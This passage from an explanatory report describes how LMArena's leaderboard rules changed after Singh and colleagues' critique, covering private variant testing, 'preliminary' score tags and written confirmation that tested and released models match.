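### The Arena's rules since then

Singh and colleagues asked the Arena to publish the score of every variant it tests, without letting companies withdraw any, and to limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. The Arena adopted neither proposal. In mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* stated that all companies may test multiple variants before a release. In the same policy, LMArena promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the leaderboard.

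Arena later added two rules. Since September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, a model that a company tested anonymously before release carries a "preliminary" tag until it has collected enough fresh votes, which warns readers that its score may partly reflect luck. The other rule addresses the mismatch between tested and released models that occurred with Llama 4, but it covers only models that appear on the leaderboard before their general release. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, the company must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

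A later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps both rules. Companies can also still withdraw an unreleased model during testing, and the Arena still shares the test results only with the company. Leaderboard readers therefore can't tell whether a model was a company's only attempt or the best of 27.
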